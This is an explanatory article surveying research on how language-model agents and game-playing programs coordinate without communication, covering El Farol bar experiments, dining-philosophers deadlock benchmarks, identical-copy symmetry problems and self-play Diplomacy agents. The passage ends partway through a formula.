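At the conference, scholars want to go where others go. *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994) describes the opposite case, named after El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Each week, 100 people decide separately whether to go, knowing only how many came in past weeks. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 come. A forecast that they all share cannot be right, because everyone goes if they all expect a quiet night, and nobody goes if they all expect a crowd.

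Arthur simulated people who predict attendance with simple rules of thumb. If the last five weeks drew 76, 40, 56, 22 and 35 people, "the same as last week" predicts 35, "the same as five weeks ago" predicts 76, and "as far above 50 as last week was below it" predicts 65. Each simulated person received a few such rules at random and acted on whichever had been most accurate so far. Average attendance settled at 60. At any time, about 40% of the rules in use predicted more than 60 and the rest predicted fewer, but the rules in each group kept changing. Regular cycles disappeared because once some people could predict a busy week, they stayed home.

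This balance depends on people using different rules. Arthur notes that if every rule predicted fewer than 60 people, all 100 would always come. If everyone had the same set of rules and the same attendance record, they would all trust the same rule, so each week they would either all come or all stay home. Copies of one language model reading the same history could come close to this.

### Language models at the bar

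Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, put three or four language-model agents in an El Farol problem with one or two places. They present it as a model of devices that share electricity, bandwidth or computing power. In each round, every agent chose to go or stay, and the system overloaded if more agents went than there were places. The agents knew the number of players and places and saw the attendance for the last 5 to 10 rounds, but they could not communicate. Each received one of six personality prompts, such as "optimist" or "risk-averse", though the "neutral" one added nothing.

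The study covers 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds, with 154 agents in total. The smaller models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, and the larger ones were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Mori and Johnson compared them with agents that go at random with probability C/N, where C is the number of places and N the number of agents, so that average demand equals capacity. With three agents and one place, each goes with probability 1/3. An overload needs at least two of them to go:

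3 × (1/3)² × (2/3) + (1/3)³ = 7/27 ≈ 25.9%

With four agents and two places, each goes with probability 1/2, and an overload needs at least three:

4 × (1/2)⁴ + (1/2)⁴ = 5/16 = 31.25%

In the runs with four agents and two places, the larger models overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds and the smaller ones in 53.8%. These figures are comparable only to the 31.25% baseline. Mori and Johnson conclude that more capable agents can make a shared system less safe.

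Personality prompts made a bigger difference than model size. In runs with three larger models and one place, groups of risk-averse agents overloaded the place 25% of the time, contrarians 70%, trend-followers 81% and optimists 89%.

Mori and Johnson also sorted the 154 agents by behavior into three "tribes". The opportunistic agents (48.1%) went in about 85% of rounds, the aggressive (27.3%) in 59% and the conservative (24.7%) in 20%. The sorting pools agents from 43 separate runs, so most members of a tribe never played together, although the word "tribe" suggests groups that form during play.

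### What the payoffs reward

The random baseline is a sensible target for an engineer who wants demand to match capacity. The agents had a different goal, which was to maximize their own payoff. An agent scored +1 for going when there was room or for staying away when the system overloaded, and −1 otherwise. Its best choice therefore depends on how many of the others go:

| Others who go | Payoff for going | Payoff for staying |
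|---|---|---|
| Fewer than C | +1 | −1 |
| Exactly C | −1 | −1 |
| More than C | −1 | +1 |

As at the doorway, a mixed strategy that all the agents share is an equilibrium when going and staying pay the same on average. Here that happens when "fewer than C others go" is exactly as likely as "more than C others go". With three agents and one place, each going with probability p, the condition is

(1 − p)² = p²

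so p = 1/2, and the system overloads 50% of the time. With four agents and two places, it is

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² = p³

which simplifies to p³ − 3p² + 1 = 0 and gives p ≈ 0.653. The chance that at least three agents go is then 4p³(1 − p) + p⁴, or about 56.8%.

| Overload rate | Three agents, one place | Four agents, two places |
|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | 25.9% | 31.25% |
| Symmetric equilibrium | 50% | 56.8% |
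| Smaller models | No comparable figure | 53.8% |
| Larger models | 25% to 89%, depending on personality | 72.5% |

The smaller models' overload rate was thus slightly below that of agents that randomize in equilibrium. The larger models' rate was still well above it, but by 16 percentage points instead of 41.

An agent that wants a high payoff also has a reason to abandon the baseline. If three of the four agents follow it, the fourth averages 0 by always going, compared with −0.375 by following it too. But if all four abandon the baseline and reach the symmetric equilibrium, each averages −0.44, which is worse than if they had all followed it.

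Other equilibria make the overload rate even harder to interpret. In one, the same two agents go every round and the other two always stay, so the system never overloads. In another, three always go and one always stays, so it overloads every round. An overload rate alone therefore can't show whether agents reasoned badly. The four agents could do better by taking turns in pairs, which would avoid all overloads and give each an average of 0, but they would have to work out the pairs without communicating. *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (Mori and Johnson, 2025) reports that 20 agents who could talk to each other formed social groups, and attendance still hovered slightly above capacity.

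Mori and Johnson discuss the gap between safety and payoff in an appendix, where they derive the 50% figure for three agents. They also warn that the comparison between larger and smaller models was not controlled, because the number of agents, the number of places, the personalities and the method of adding randomness all varied along with model size across the 43 runs. They give no confidence intervals for the two main rates and suggest that some of the behavior may come from the exact wording of the prompts.

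The 72.5% is hard to reconcile with another of their results. They place 19 of the 20 agents from the four-agent runs with larger models in the aggressive group, whose members took part in an overload in only 20.6% of rounds on average. But every overload involves at least three of the four agents, so an overload rate of 72.5% would mean that the average agent took part in one in at least 54% of rounds.

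### Crowding and correlation

Mori and Johnson's explanation for the overloads is that similar models draw similar conclusions from the same history and so move together. Their appendix gives a formula for the effect. Suppose each of N agents goes with probability p, and the correlation between any two agents' choices is ρ. Each agent contributes p(1 − p) to the variance of total demand, and each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs contributes ρp(1 − p). The total is

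Var = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

If 100 agents each go with probability 0.6 and choose independently, the number who go has a variance of 24 and a standard deviation of 4.9. A correlation of only 0.1 between each pair of choices multiplies the variance by 10.9 and raises the standard deviation to 16.2.

Dividing N by the term in square brackets gives the effective number of independent agents. Here it is 100/10.9, or about 9, so the share of agents who go varies about as much as it would among nine independent agents. Adding agents barely reduces this variation, because at a correlation of 0.1 the effective number never exceeds 10, however large the population.

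Spare capacity also protects less when agents' choices are correlated. With room for 70 and an average demand of 60, the independent agents would exceed capacity about 2% of the time, and the correlated ones about 26% of the time if their total demand roughly follows a bell curve. The same arithmetic applies to trading programs that sell on the same signal and to navigation apps that recommend the same detour.

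Correlation can't fully explain the 72.5%, however. An overload takes at least three agents, so overloads in that share of rounds require an average of at least 3 × 0.725 ≈ 2.2 agents per round, which is more than the two places. The larger models therefore also went too often. Four independent agents would produce the same overload rate if each went about 74% of the time. In the single-personality runs, the measured correlations between agents were small even among the optimists, who overloaded the system in 89% of rounds. Having agents go less often would fix a problem like that, but making them more varied or more random would not.

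Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied correlation more directly with seven agents built on very small language models. Each model received recent attendance figures as a string of digits, and separate code converted its prediction of the next digit into a probability of going. With fewer than four places, agents that chose at random, going with probability C/N (places divided by agents), caused the fewest overloads, and identical models that adjusted by trial and error caused the most. With four or more places, different models that adjusted by trial and error did best.

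Johnson attributes the difference to how many agents move as a block. The variance of demand grows with the sum of the squared block sizes, which is 49 for one block of seven and 19 for blocks of three, three and one. The random agents had one advantage in the comparison, because their probability of going was set using the capacity, which the other agents did not know.

Showing agents more of what the others have done can make crowding worse. Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, ran a 20-round El Farol game with ten copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Going to the bar paid 10 if fewer than seven agents went and −2 otherwise. Staying home always paid 1. The agents' combined score, which counted later rounds slightly less, was 192 when each agent saw only its own history and the group's last attendance. It fell to 125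 when every agent could also see all the others' past moves, which is less than the 128 they would have earned by all staying home every round.

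## Can language models coordinate when they cannot take turns?

The dining philosophers problem, a classic computer science puzzle, is a useful test of timing because it can run with or without turns. Several philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbors, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up their left fork at the same moment, no fork remains, and each waits for a neighbor who is also waiting. Engineers call this a deadlock, and it also occurs when computer programs each hold one resource and wait for another.

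*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) gave the puzzle to groups of agents that all ran the same language model. At each step, an agent could grab its left or right fork, release whatever it held, or wait. It saw the state of its own two forks but not the rest of the table. An agent with both forks ate automatically and put them down. If two agents reached for the same fork, the lower-numbered agent got it.

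Episodes lasted up to 30 steps. An episode counted as a deadlock as soon as the agents held every fork and none had two, even though an agent could still have released its fork on the next step. The agents all chose at once in one version and acted one at a time in the other, where each saw the result of the previous action.

| Five agents, default prompt | Deadlocks, all at once | Deadlocks, with turns | Meals per episode, all at once |
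|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% | 13.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% | 13.7 |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% | 13.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% | 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% | 4.4 |
| Random choice | 13% | 0% | 9.1 |

Each rate comes from only 20 or 30 episodes, so the gap between GPT-5.2 and random choice could be due to chance. The deadlock rate is also a poor guide to how much a group ate. Grok's agents deadlocked almost three times as often as GPT-5.2's but ate about as many meals, presumably because many of their deadlocks came late.

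Claude's deadlocks under turn-taking were of a different kind. In those episodes, its agents spent about 36% of their actions waiting, compared with 11% for Gemini's agents. No agent held two forks or released one before time ran out. Hasan and BusiReddyGari counted these standoffs as deadlocks too.

The comparison between the two timings may be slightly uneven. The paper describes the version with turns both as all five philosophers acting in order within each step and as only one acting per step. The meal counts fit the second description, since GPT-5.2's group averaged about 3.5 meals with turns and Gemini's averaged 1.7. If the second description is right, an episode with turns had 30 actions instead of 150, which left fewer chances to deadlock. Gemini's 0% deadlock rate is also weak evidence of how well its agents shared the forks.

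### What removed the deadlocks

Hasan and BusiReddyGari tried several remedies on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that deadlocked most. All these runs used simultaneous moves.

| Change | Deadlocks | Meals per episode |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 4.4 |
| One round of messages | 87% | 4.2 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 16.7 |
| Five rounds of messages | 5% | 16.0 |
| Memory of the last five steps | 90% | 8.2 |
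| Rule for which fork to take first | 0% | 22.0 |
| Advice to wait sometimes | 0% | 8.3 |
| Advice to predict the neighbors | 5% | 17.6 |
| Ten agents instead of five | 10% | 33.3 |

The rule for taking forks worked best among the groups of five. Even-numbered philosophers took the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left, so most philosophers reached for the same fork as a neighbor. One got it and the other waited without a fork. At a table of five, the philosophers picked up only three forks in the first step, which left two free for someone to complete a pair.

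The advice to sometimes wait also ended the deadlocks, but the group ate less than agents choosing at random. The success of the advice to predict the neighbors is harder to interpret, because the same prompt told agents to consider waiting if everyone was likely to grab at once. That hint may have helped as much as any prediction did.

With one round of messages, two neighbors can both announce that they will take the left fork, and neither can reply before acting. With three rounds, they can respond to each other's plans first, and Gemini's agents then did what they had announced 76% of the time. The extra rounds could help because the agents had different names and a model's output varies somewhat from one call to the next. Agents identical in every respect would all keep sending the same message. Messaging multiplied the number of model calls by four or five.

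Deadlock is less likely at a larger table partly because more philosophers must choose the same side. If every philosopher grabs a fork in the first step and picks a side by coin toss, they deadlock only when all choose the same side. The chance is about 6% with five philosophers, or 2 × (1/2)⁵, and 0.2% with ten. This does not fully explain Gemini's improvement. If five of its agents all grabbed the same side in the first step 90% of the time, ten such agents acting independently would still do so about 81% of the time. Either most deadlocks took longer to develop or the agents behaved differently in the bigger group.

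Hasan and BusiReddyGari found that deadlock rates ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the model, even under the same protocol (the rules around the agents). They tested most of the remedies only on Gemini. Their conclusion that the protocol, and not the model's capability, determines whether agents coordinate is therefore too strong.

### Newer models at the same table

Language models can work out the remedy when they design a protocol for all the philosophers. *TraceFix* (2026) reports that a model asked to do this for seven philosophers produced a correct order for picking up the forks on its first attempt. An agent in the puzzle decides only for itself, however, and even the best order is of little use if its neighbors follow a different one.

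*Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested newer models in a version where agents always act one at a time, in an order reshuffled each round. With five philosophers, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 deadlocked in 10% of episodes, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30% and GPT-5.4 in 53%. The prompts and actions differed from those in *DPBench*, so GPT-5.4's result does not show that it coordinates worse than GPT-5.2.

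It does show that taking turns is not enough to prevent deadlock. Suppose each philosopher takes the left fork if it is free. The first four do so one after another, and then the fifth finds its left fork free too and takes it, which completes the deadlock. The fifth could see that its neighbor held the fork on its right, but not that all the others already had one fork each.

### Why sameness helps agents match and stops them differing

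Suppose two copies of an agent choose among K options with the same probabilities p₁, …, p_K, and independently of each other. The chance that they match is

p₁² + p₂² + … + p_K²

The chance that two copies of the same policy match can reach 1, because both can always pick the same option. The chance that they differ is 1 minus the chance that they match. It is highest when all K options are equally likely, and even then it is only 1 − 1/K. At the doorway K is 2, so two robots with the same policy can split into one that goes and one that waits at most half the time.

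*Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) proves the general version for any number of agents and calls the problem the symmetry trap. To test it, the researchers gave two agents at most ten steps to collect eight targets. In the competitive task, an agent collected a target only if the other chose a different one. In the cooperative task, both had to choose the same one.

A perfect competitive run takes four steps, with 8, 6, 4 and then 2 targets left. For copies with the same probabilities, the chance of achieving it is at most

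7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 ≈ 27%

Two copies of Qwen3.5-35B, prompted to reason and then act, completed 41% of competitive episodes and 97% of cooperative ones. Yuan and colleagues then showed one of the two agents the list of targets in reverse order. Success rose to 95% in the competitive version and fell to 0% in the cooperative one. Each agent apparently chose whatever stood out in its own list, so reversing one list led them to different targets, which helped when they had to choose differently and hurt when they had to choose the same target.

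Asking each agent to predict its partner's choice shifted the results in the same direction but by less, to 73% and 87%. The agents were copies of the same model, so each mostly predicted what it would have done itself. These predictions were right more than 90% of the time when the agents had to match, but only about 30% of the time when they had to differ.

*Theory of Scene* improves coordination by instructing each agent to work out whether the team must share a target or divide the targets up, put the targets in an order that its partner would also arrive at, and take the part that belongs to its role. With these instructions, the pair finished 99.3% of competitive episodes when the agents were labelled "leader" and "follower", but only 12.7% when identical descriptions replaced the labels. The labels were not enough on their own, since agents that had them without the instructions finished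 only 41%.

Replacing one of the two Qwen agents with Gemma-4-26B raised competitive success without the special instructions from 41% to 53%, a smaller gain than one might expect. Two models from different companies can still pick the same obvious target.

### One-shot games between copies

In these collection tasks, agents could try again after a collision. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had copies of 13 models play single rounds without messages, after telling them that the other players ran the same model. They scored the players' joint result from −1 (the worst) to 1 (the best), with 0 meaning the players did as well together as in the game's worst symmetric Nash equilibrium. In Monica and Gary's game, the mixed equilibrium would score 0 and going to the same event would score 1.

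All 13 models averaged above 0 in the two-player games. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored between 0.77 and 1.00, depending on the number of actions, while the smallest model scored about 0.2. Scoring above 0 is not always impressive, because in a game that only requires matching, two simple programs that always pick the same action would score 1.

Games that require players to differ gave the opposite result for several smaller models. Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 2 9B scored below −0.5, close to the worst possible outcome. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did much better. Sinishaw and colleagues attribute the low scores to the copies reasoning alike from the same information, with no player number or other signal to break the tie.

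Scores fell when two teams of two or three agents played each other. With two actions to choose from, eight of the eleven models scored below 0 in coordination games and in congestion games, where everyone does worse when players crowd onto one option. With three actions, nearly all the models scored below 0 in nearly every type of game. Sinishaw and colleagues suggest that each added action multiplies the combinations an agent must consider. They left Gemini and GPT-5.6 out of the team games because of the cost, so these results cover only models with up to 14 billion parameters.

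### Unfamiliar partners

Agents from different developers don't even have the advantage of being copies of each other. In zero-shot coordination, independently developed agents must work together without practice or prior agreement. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a set of small games. In Cat & Dog, Alice sees an animal and Bob must guess which it is. She can switch a light on or leave it off for free, or give up 5 points to remove the wall between them. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10.

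Alice and Bob have never agreed on what the light means, though using it looks like the better choice. In one episode, Gemini 3 Pro as Alice used "on" for cat, but GPT-5.2 as Bob interpreted "on" as naturally meaning dog. Removing the wall would have guaranteed them 5. Alice and Bob take turns in this game, so simultaneous moves did not cause the failure.

When paired with copies of themselves, Grok 4.1 Fast still lost points or broke even in 53% of games, and GPT-5.2 did in 9%. Telling the agents that their partner was an identical copy made things worse. GPT-5.2 then removed the wall only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. It seems to have assumed that a copy would interpret the light the same way, though its own interpretation was not consistent.

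In the Narrow Tunnel game, two agents move at the same time and must swap places through a gap that fits only one of them. The game is similar to the doorway, except that the agents can keep trying. Grok always got through, and GPT-5.2 failed in 2% of games. Hayler and colleagues built the game after two driverless Waymo cars hesitated at a narrow passage, each trying to give way to the other.

Mistakes carry a larger penalty in Brittle Bridge. Two agents must cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it for more than one turn, and a collapse loses 1,000 points. Grok's pairs collapsed the bridge in 14% of games and averaged −150 points.

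Hayler and colleagues then gave all the agents a short written principle telling them to avoid any action that depends on an arbitrary convention or on roles the players could just as well swap. Both models now removed the wall in every game of Cat & Dog. On the bridge, Grok's collapses stopped, but its failure rate rose to 30% because each agent waited for the other to go first. The principle also lowered Grok's score in a ten-round version of the light game, where partners have time to establish a signal. Its average fell from 96 to 50, the amount a pair gets by paying for certainty every round.

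### Matching without a reason to match

People often coordinate on an option because it stands out. Many choose 1, 50 or 100 when asked to pick the same number from 1 to 100 as a stranger. The economist Thomas Schelling called such choices focal points. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with people who had answered 28 multiple-choice questions in earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. It measures coordination as the chance that two randomly chosen players give the same answer, adjusted for the number of options.

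When told only to pick an answer, the models matched each other more often than people did. When told to coordinate, people matched each other more often than before. The models kept up with them on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the obvious answer more often depended on shared culture. The models tended to choose options that were central in some way.

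More reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote long justifications and then chose the first option in the list, but models could not coordinate that way because Aharon and colleagues had shuffled the options. Asking for the answer most culturally relevant to humans worked much better, and the models then did as well as people or better. This prompt helps agents make the same choice, so it would not help two agents at a doorway, where one needs to go and the other needs to wait.

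### Results on the newest models

In *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context*, Wang (2026) tested four recent models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Every agent received the same question and had no memory, name or messages. Wang first asked the models to choose between two options with given probabilities. They chose the more likely option every time, even when their written reasoning stated the probabilities correctly. A model that does this cannot play a mixed strategy, which identical agents at a doorway need.

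Wang then offered them a die, a tool that picks an option at random with whatever weights the agent sets. In one test, twelve agents, six going in each direction, traveled around a circular track with three lanes. Each could move ahead, change lanes while moving ahead, or stay, and moves that clashed did not happen. In an average round, about three of GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve agents were stuck without the die, compared with fewer than one and a half with it.

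The difference came from how often an agent changed its answer. When a blocked agent faced the same situation again, GPT-6.2 Astra changed its answer about one time in twenty, and Claude Opus 5.5 about every other time. Two GPT-6.2 Astra agents that met head-on could therefore stay stuck. The Claude Opus 5.5 agents formed one-way lanes without the die, and using it slowed them down.

A second test required models to use chance more deliberately. On a grid of 81 agents, each chose one of three roles and tried to differ from its six neighbors. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes rolled the die to accept a slightly worse position, and the conflicts disappeared after 22 rounds in one run and 34 in another. The other three models still had between 17 and 22 conflicts after 40 rounds. Neighbors never moved at the same time, so the grid tests whether a model uses randomness to escape a bad arrangement but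 doesn't test timing. Both tests are small, with one or two runs for each model and condition.

Newer models did not improve steadily in Cat & Dog either. Hayler and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol chose the safe option far less often than the older GPT-5.2, although Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose it more often when they reasoned for longer.

### Is training on dialogue the cause?

After training a chat model on general text, developers fine-tune it largely on conversations in which one party writes while the other waits. The model might learn from these conversations to assume that the situation it sees won't change until it acts. That assumption is correct in a conversation but wrong in the dining philosophers problem, where all the philosophers act at the same time.

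*DPBench* cannot test this idea, because it varied the timing but not the models' training. Its random agents had no training, and their deadlock rate still fell from 13% to 0% when they took turns. A two-line program that takes the left fork and then the right would deadlock every time if all its copies moved at once, so identical, predictable agents can produce the failure whether or not training made them that way.

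The failures also depend less on timing than the idea predicts. Claude Opus 4.5 deadlocked as often with turns as without, and agents misread each other in Cat & Dog, where they take turns. Dialogue training could still contribute by making a model's answers more repetitive, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are both chat models and differed widely in how often they repeated themselves.

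One attempt to reduce deadlock through training failed, though it was a weak test. Hasan and BusiReddyGari trained Qwen3-14B on the philosophers' puzzle for 16 steps, and its deadlock rate rose from 87% to 90%. The reward gave 1 point for avoiding deadlock and at most half a point for meals, so agents could score well without eating. Mistral-Small 24B, which they did not train, scored 0.83 with no meals. The agents also took turns throughout training, so the experiment did not test the effect of practice with simultaneous moves.

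A better experiment would make several copies of a model that has had no dialogue training. Half would train on games with turns and half on the same games with simultaneous moves, with equal amounts of text, equal numbers of actions and the same reward. Both groups would then play new games, both with turns and with simultaneous moves. Suppose both groups deadlocked in 10% of games with turns, but in simultaneous games the models trained on turns deadlocked 60% of the time and the others 50%. Simultaneous moves would then add 40 percentage points to the deadlock rate even for models that had practiced them, and training on turns would add another 10.

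Partners in those tests should come from separate training runs, because copies that trained together may have learned a convention that other agents don't share. Each agent should also forecast its partner's move before choosing its own. If training on turn-taking causes the coordination failures, models trained that way should forecast that their partners will stand still more often than other models do. None of the studies described here has made this comparison, including those that tested models released since mid-2026.

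## What did Diplomacy agents trained by search and self-play show?

In Diplomacy, each of seven players controls one European power: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The map has 75 provinces, and 34 of them are supply centers, which let a player build armies and fleets. Whoever controls 18 supply centers wins. Each turn, the players write secret orders for all their units and reveal them together. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighboring province, or support another unit's hold or move, and fleets can carry armies across water. There are no dice and all units are equally strong, so an attack on an occupied province succeeds only if it has more support than the defense. Players can support each other's units, but support for a move counts only if the order names the exact move that the other player makes. In the full game, the players negotiate before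 every turn, but their promises are not binding. In the no-press version, also called gunboat, they can communicate only through their orders.

Many games end in a draw. Researchers usually score a draw by squaring each player's number of supply centers and dividing by the sum of all the squares. If three survivors hold 16, 12 and 6 centers, they score 59%, 33% and 8%. The seven players' scores add to 100%, so the average is 14.3%.

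Between 2019 and 2022, Diplomacy agents went from beating rule-based programs to beating most human players. Together, they amount to a series of experiments on what a planner should assume about the other players. The agents are now old, and their scores don't measure what current models can do.

| Agent | Year | Assumption about the other players |
|---|---|---|
| DipNet | 2019 | None (it copies human play) |
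| FPPI-2 | 2020 | They play like earlier versions of the agent |
| SearchBot | 2020 | They look for an equilibrium this turn and play like humans afterwards |
| DORA | 2021 | They play like the agent itself |
| Diplodocus | 2022 | They play like humans, but avoid costly mistakes to varying degrees |
| Cicero | 2022 | Their messages are also evidence of what they will do |

### Copying human players

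Philip Paquette and colleagues trained DipNet to imitate human players, using about 150,000 of their games. According to *No Press Diplomacy* (2019), DipNet beat the best rule-based programs. They then trained a second version, starting from the first, by reinforcement learning in games between copies of itself.

Bakhtin and colleagues' 2022 paper on Diplodocus describes the self-play version of DipNet as stronger among self-play agents and weaker among agents that imitate humans. Tests support the first half of that description better than the second. When Gray and colleagues put one imitation DipNet among six self-play copies, it scored 6.7%. One self-play copy among six imitation copies scored 18.9%, which is above average. Anthony and colleagues repeated both tests and got 8.3% and 15.1%. In both studies, the self-play version scored about one percentage point less than the imitation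 version against six copies of a newer imitation policy, but that difference may be too small to mean much.

The clearer change was in how the agents cooperated. *No Press Diplomacy* reports that 7.4% of the imitation agent's support orders were for other players' units, compared with 9.1% of the self-play agent's. However, 5.3% of the self-play agent's orders supporting other players were effective, compared with 10.2% of the imitation agent's.

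### Responding to earlier versions of the agent

DipNet does not forecast what the other players will do. Anthony and colleagues added a forecast using sampled best response. The program samples a set of candidate actions for its own power and several combinations of orders that the other six might give. It works out the position that each candidate would produce against each combination. A value network, a neural network trained to predict final results, scores those positions, and the program plays the candidate with the highest average score.

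The agent plays many games against itself this way. New networks learn to predict its choices and the results, and the process repeats. The first networks imitate humans, and they still supply half of the candidate actions in later rounds.

Anthony and colleagues compared three ways of forecasting the other players' moves. Iterated best response uses the latest network. FPPI-2 uses a randomly chosen earlier network, which approximates fictitious play. FPPI-1 trains a single network to imitate the average of all the best responses so far, then computes a best response to that network.

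| Score of one agent among six others | Six DipNets | Six FPPI-2 agents |
|---|---|---|
| DipNet | 14.2% | 0.8% |
| FPPI-1 | 26.4% | 4.5% |
| Iterated best response | 20.7% | 10.9% |
| FPPI-2 | 19.4% | 12.7% |

All three agents beat DipNet, but their ranking depended on their opponents. Of the three, FPPI-2 did best against other self-play agents and worst against DipNet. Scores against DipNet leveled off early in training, while scores against a mix of the new agents kept rising, so later training mostly improved the agents' play against each other.

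### SearchBot

Gray and colleagues trained SearchBot's imitation policy on 46,148 games from webdiplomacy.net, using only the orders of players with above-average ratings. They did not use self-play training. On each turn, the agent runs regret matching over the actions most likely under this policy for each of the seven powers. To score an action, it simulates the next two or three rounds of movement, with the imitation policy choosing everyone's orders, and a value network then estimates the final scores. The search repeats this 256 to 4,096 times per turn, which takes 2 to 20 minutes.

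SearchBot's calculation treats the other players as choosing this turn's orders as carefully as SearchBot does, and as playing like ordinary humans from the next turn on.

Gray and colleagues show the search's calculation for an opening turn. In Turkey's most common opening, a fleet moves into the Black Sea and an army into Bulgaria, leaving a second army in Smyrna. The imitation policy sends that army to Constantinople 62% of the time and to Armenia, on the Russian border, 25% of the time. After 512 repetitions, the search assigns 83% to Armenia and 3% to Constantinople, although the predicted final scores for the two moves differ by only one percentage point.

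SearchBot played 116 anonymous games against humans on webdiplomacy.net and scored 26.6%, with a standard error of 3.2 points. It ranked 17th of 901 players on the site. The team fixed bugs and updated the model during the three months of play, so the score combines results from different versions of the agent.

### Should a planner expect others to plan too?

Gray and colleagues also built BRBot, which uses the same imitation policy but assumes that all other players follow it, and plays the best response to that forecast.

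| Score of one agent among six others | Six imitation agents | Six BRBots | Six SearchBots |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRBot | 69.3% | – | 11.1% |
| SearchBot | 52.7% | 17.2% | – |

BRBot did better than SearchBot when the forecast was exactly right, but worse when the other players were also planning. The choice between them therefore depends on how closely real opponents resemble the imitation policy, which these games between programs can't show.

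A planner that finds an equilibrium should also be harder to exploit. To test this, two of the world's best Diplomacy players each played against six copies of the same agent, in 35 games per agent. They averaged 39.1% against DipNet, 22.5% against the imitation policy and 5.7% against SearchBot, where they scored only in the five games they played as France. Gray and colleagues also trained an agent to exploit a fast imitation of SearchBot, because SearchBot itself was too slow to practice against. That agent did better than the experts, scoring at least 42% against the imitation. SearchBot is probably harder to exploit than its imitation, but the experiment could not measure the difference.

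SearchBot's worst mistakes came near the end of games. When one power was about to win unless the rest united against it, SearchBot sometimes kept attacking the players it needed as allies. Gray and colleagues confirmed that in some of these positions, SearchBot's list of candidate orders contained nothing that could prevent the loss. Andrew Goff, a three-time world champion, reviewed seven of the games. He gave one a score of 10 out of 10 and another a score of 2, because in that game the bot had good tactics but let a rival win.

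### Self-play finds a convention

SearchBot depended on human games for its candidate orders, value estimates and predictions of later turns. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, an agent trained without any human data. DORA starts from random networks and plays against itself. On every turn, it runs regret matching over a list of candidate actions. One network then learns to propose the actions that this search favored, and another learns to estimate the value of the position.

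Good candidate actions are hard to find. The paper shows a position in which France is doing well unless Austria plays one of two actions. Random sampling would find one of these two about once in a million tries. DORA therefore makes small changes to actions that already look good. It picks a place on the map, tries new orders for the units around it, and keeps the best result if it improves on the current policy.

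DORA did very well in a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. Leading players of that version could practice against DORA as much as they liked, and then played 26 games that counted. DORA won all 13 as Austria and scored 73% as France, the harder side. Its overall average was 87%, or 78% after a statistical correction for luck. But a program trained only to exploit DORA's weaknesses beat it 90.5% of the time.

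With seven players, the results depended on who the other six were:

| Score of one agent among six others | Six DipNets | Six SearchBots | Six DORAs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | – |
| DORA from a second training run | – | – | 3.2% |
| Similar training, starting from human play | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% |

A single scale of strength can't explain these numbers. Six DORAs held a lone SearchBot to 1.1%, so DORA is not simply the weaker agent. It is not simply the stronger one either, because a lone DORA did not score more than 14.3%, an equal one-seventh share, against six SearchBots.

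A second DORA training run used the same method and differed only in its random starting point, but the agent it produced scored 3.2% against six copies of the first DORA. The first DORA scored 7.5% against six copies of the second agent.

Bakhtin and colleagues explain this by the need to match support orders exactly. Suppose France has an army in Burgundy and Italy has one in Tyrolia, and both want to drive a German army out of Munich, which borders both provinces. To succeed, one of them must attack with the other's support. If both attack, neither is strong enough to take Munich, and if both support, nobody moves. As in the doorway example, agents that train together settle on one solution, and an outsider who has learned the other will keep giving support that has no effect.

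An agent that doesn't fit in with the other players does much worse, but each of the others gains little. When one SearchBot plays six DORAs, it scores 1.1%. The DORAs share the remaining 98.9%, or about 16.5% each, which is only 2.2 points more than the 14.3% they would average among themselves.

Agents trained by self-play learn one convention, but unfamiliar players may follow another. The starting point of training matters: among SearchBots, whose play also comes from human data, the agent that started from human play scored three times as high as DORA. But as the outsider among six DORAs, it did no better than the second DORA, so knowing human conventions helps only with players who share them.

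### Anchoring a planner to human play

An agent that starts from human play can still drift away from it during training. Bakhtin and colleagues found that both DORA and a version that started from networks trained on human games moved further from human play as training went on. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, had already found that after training, DORA's most likely order matched the human's only 29.1% of the time, compared with 37.8% for the agent that started from human play.

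Their remedy, piKL, is a form of hedge that charges each player for straying from human play. Player i chooses a policy πᵢ to maximize

uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ D(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

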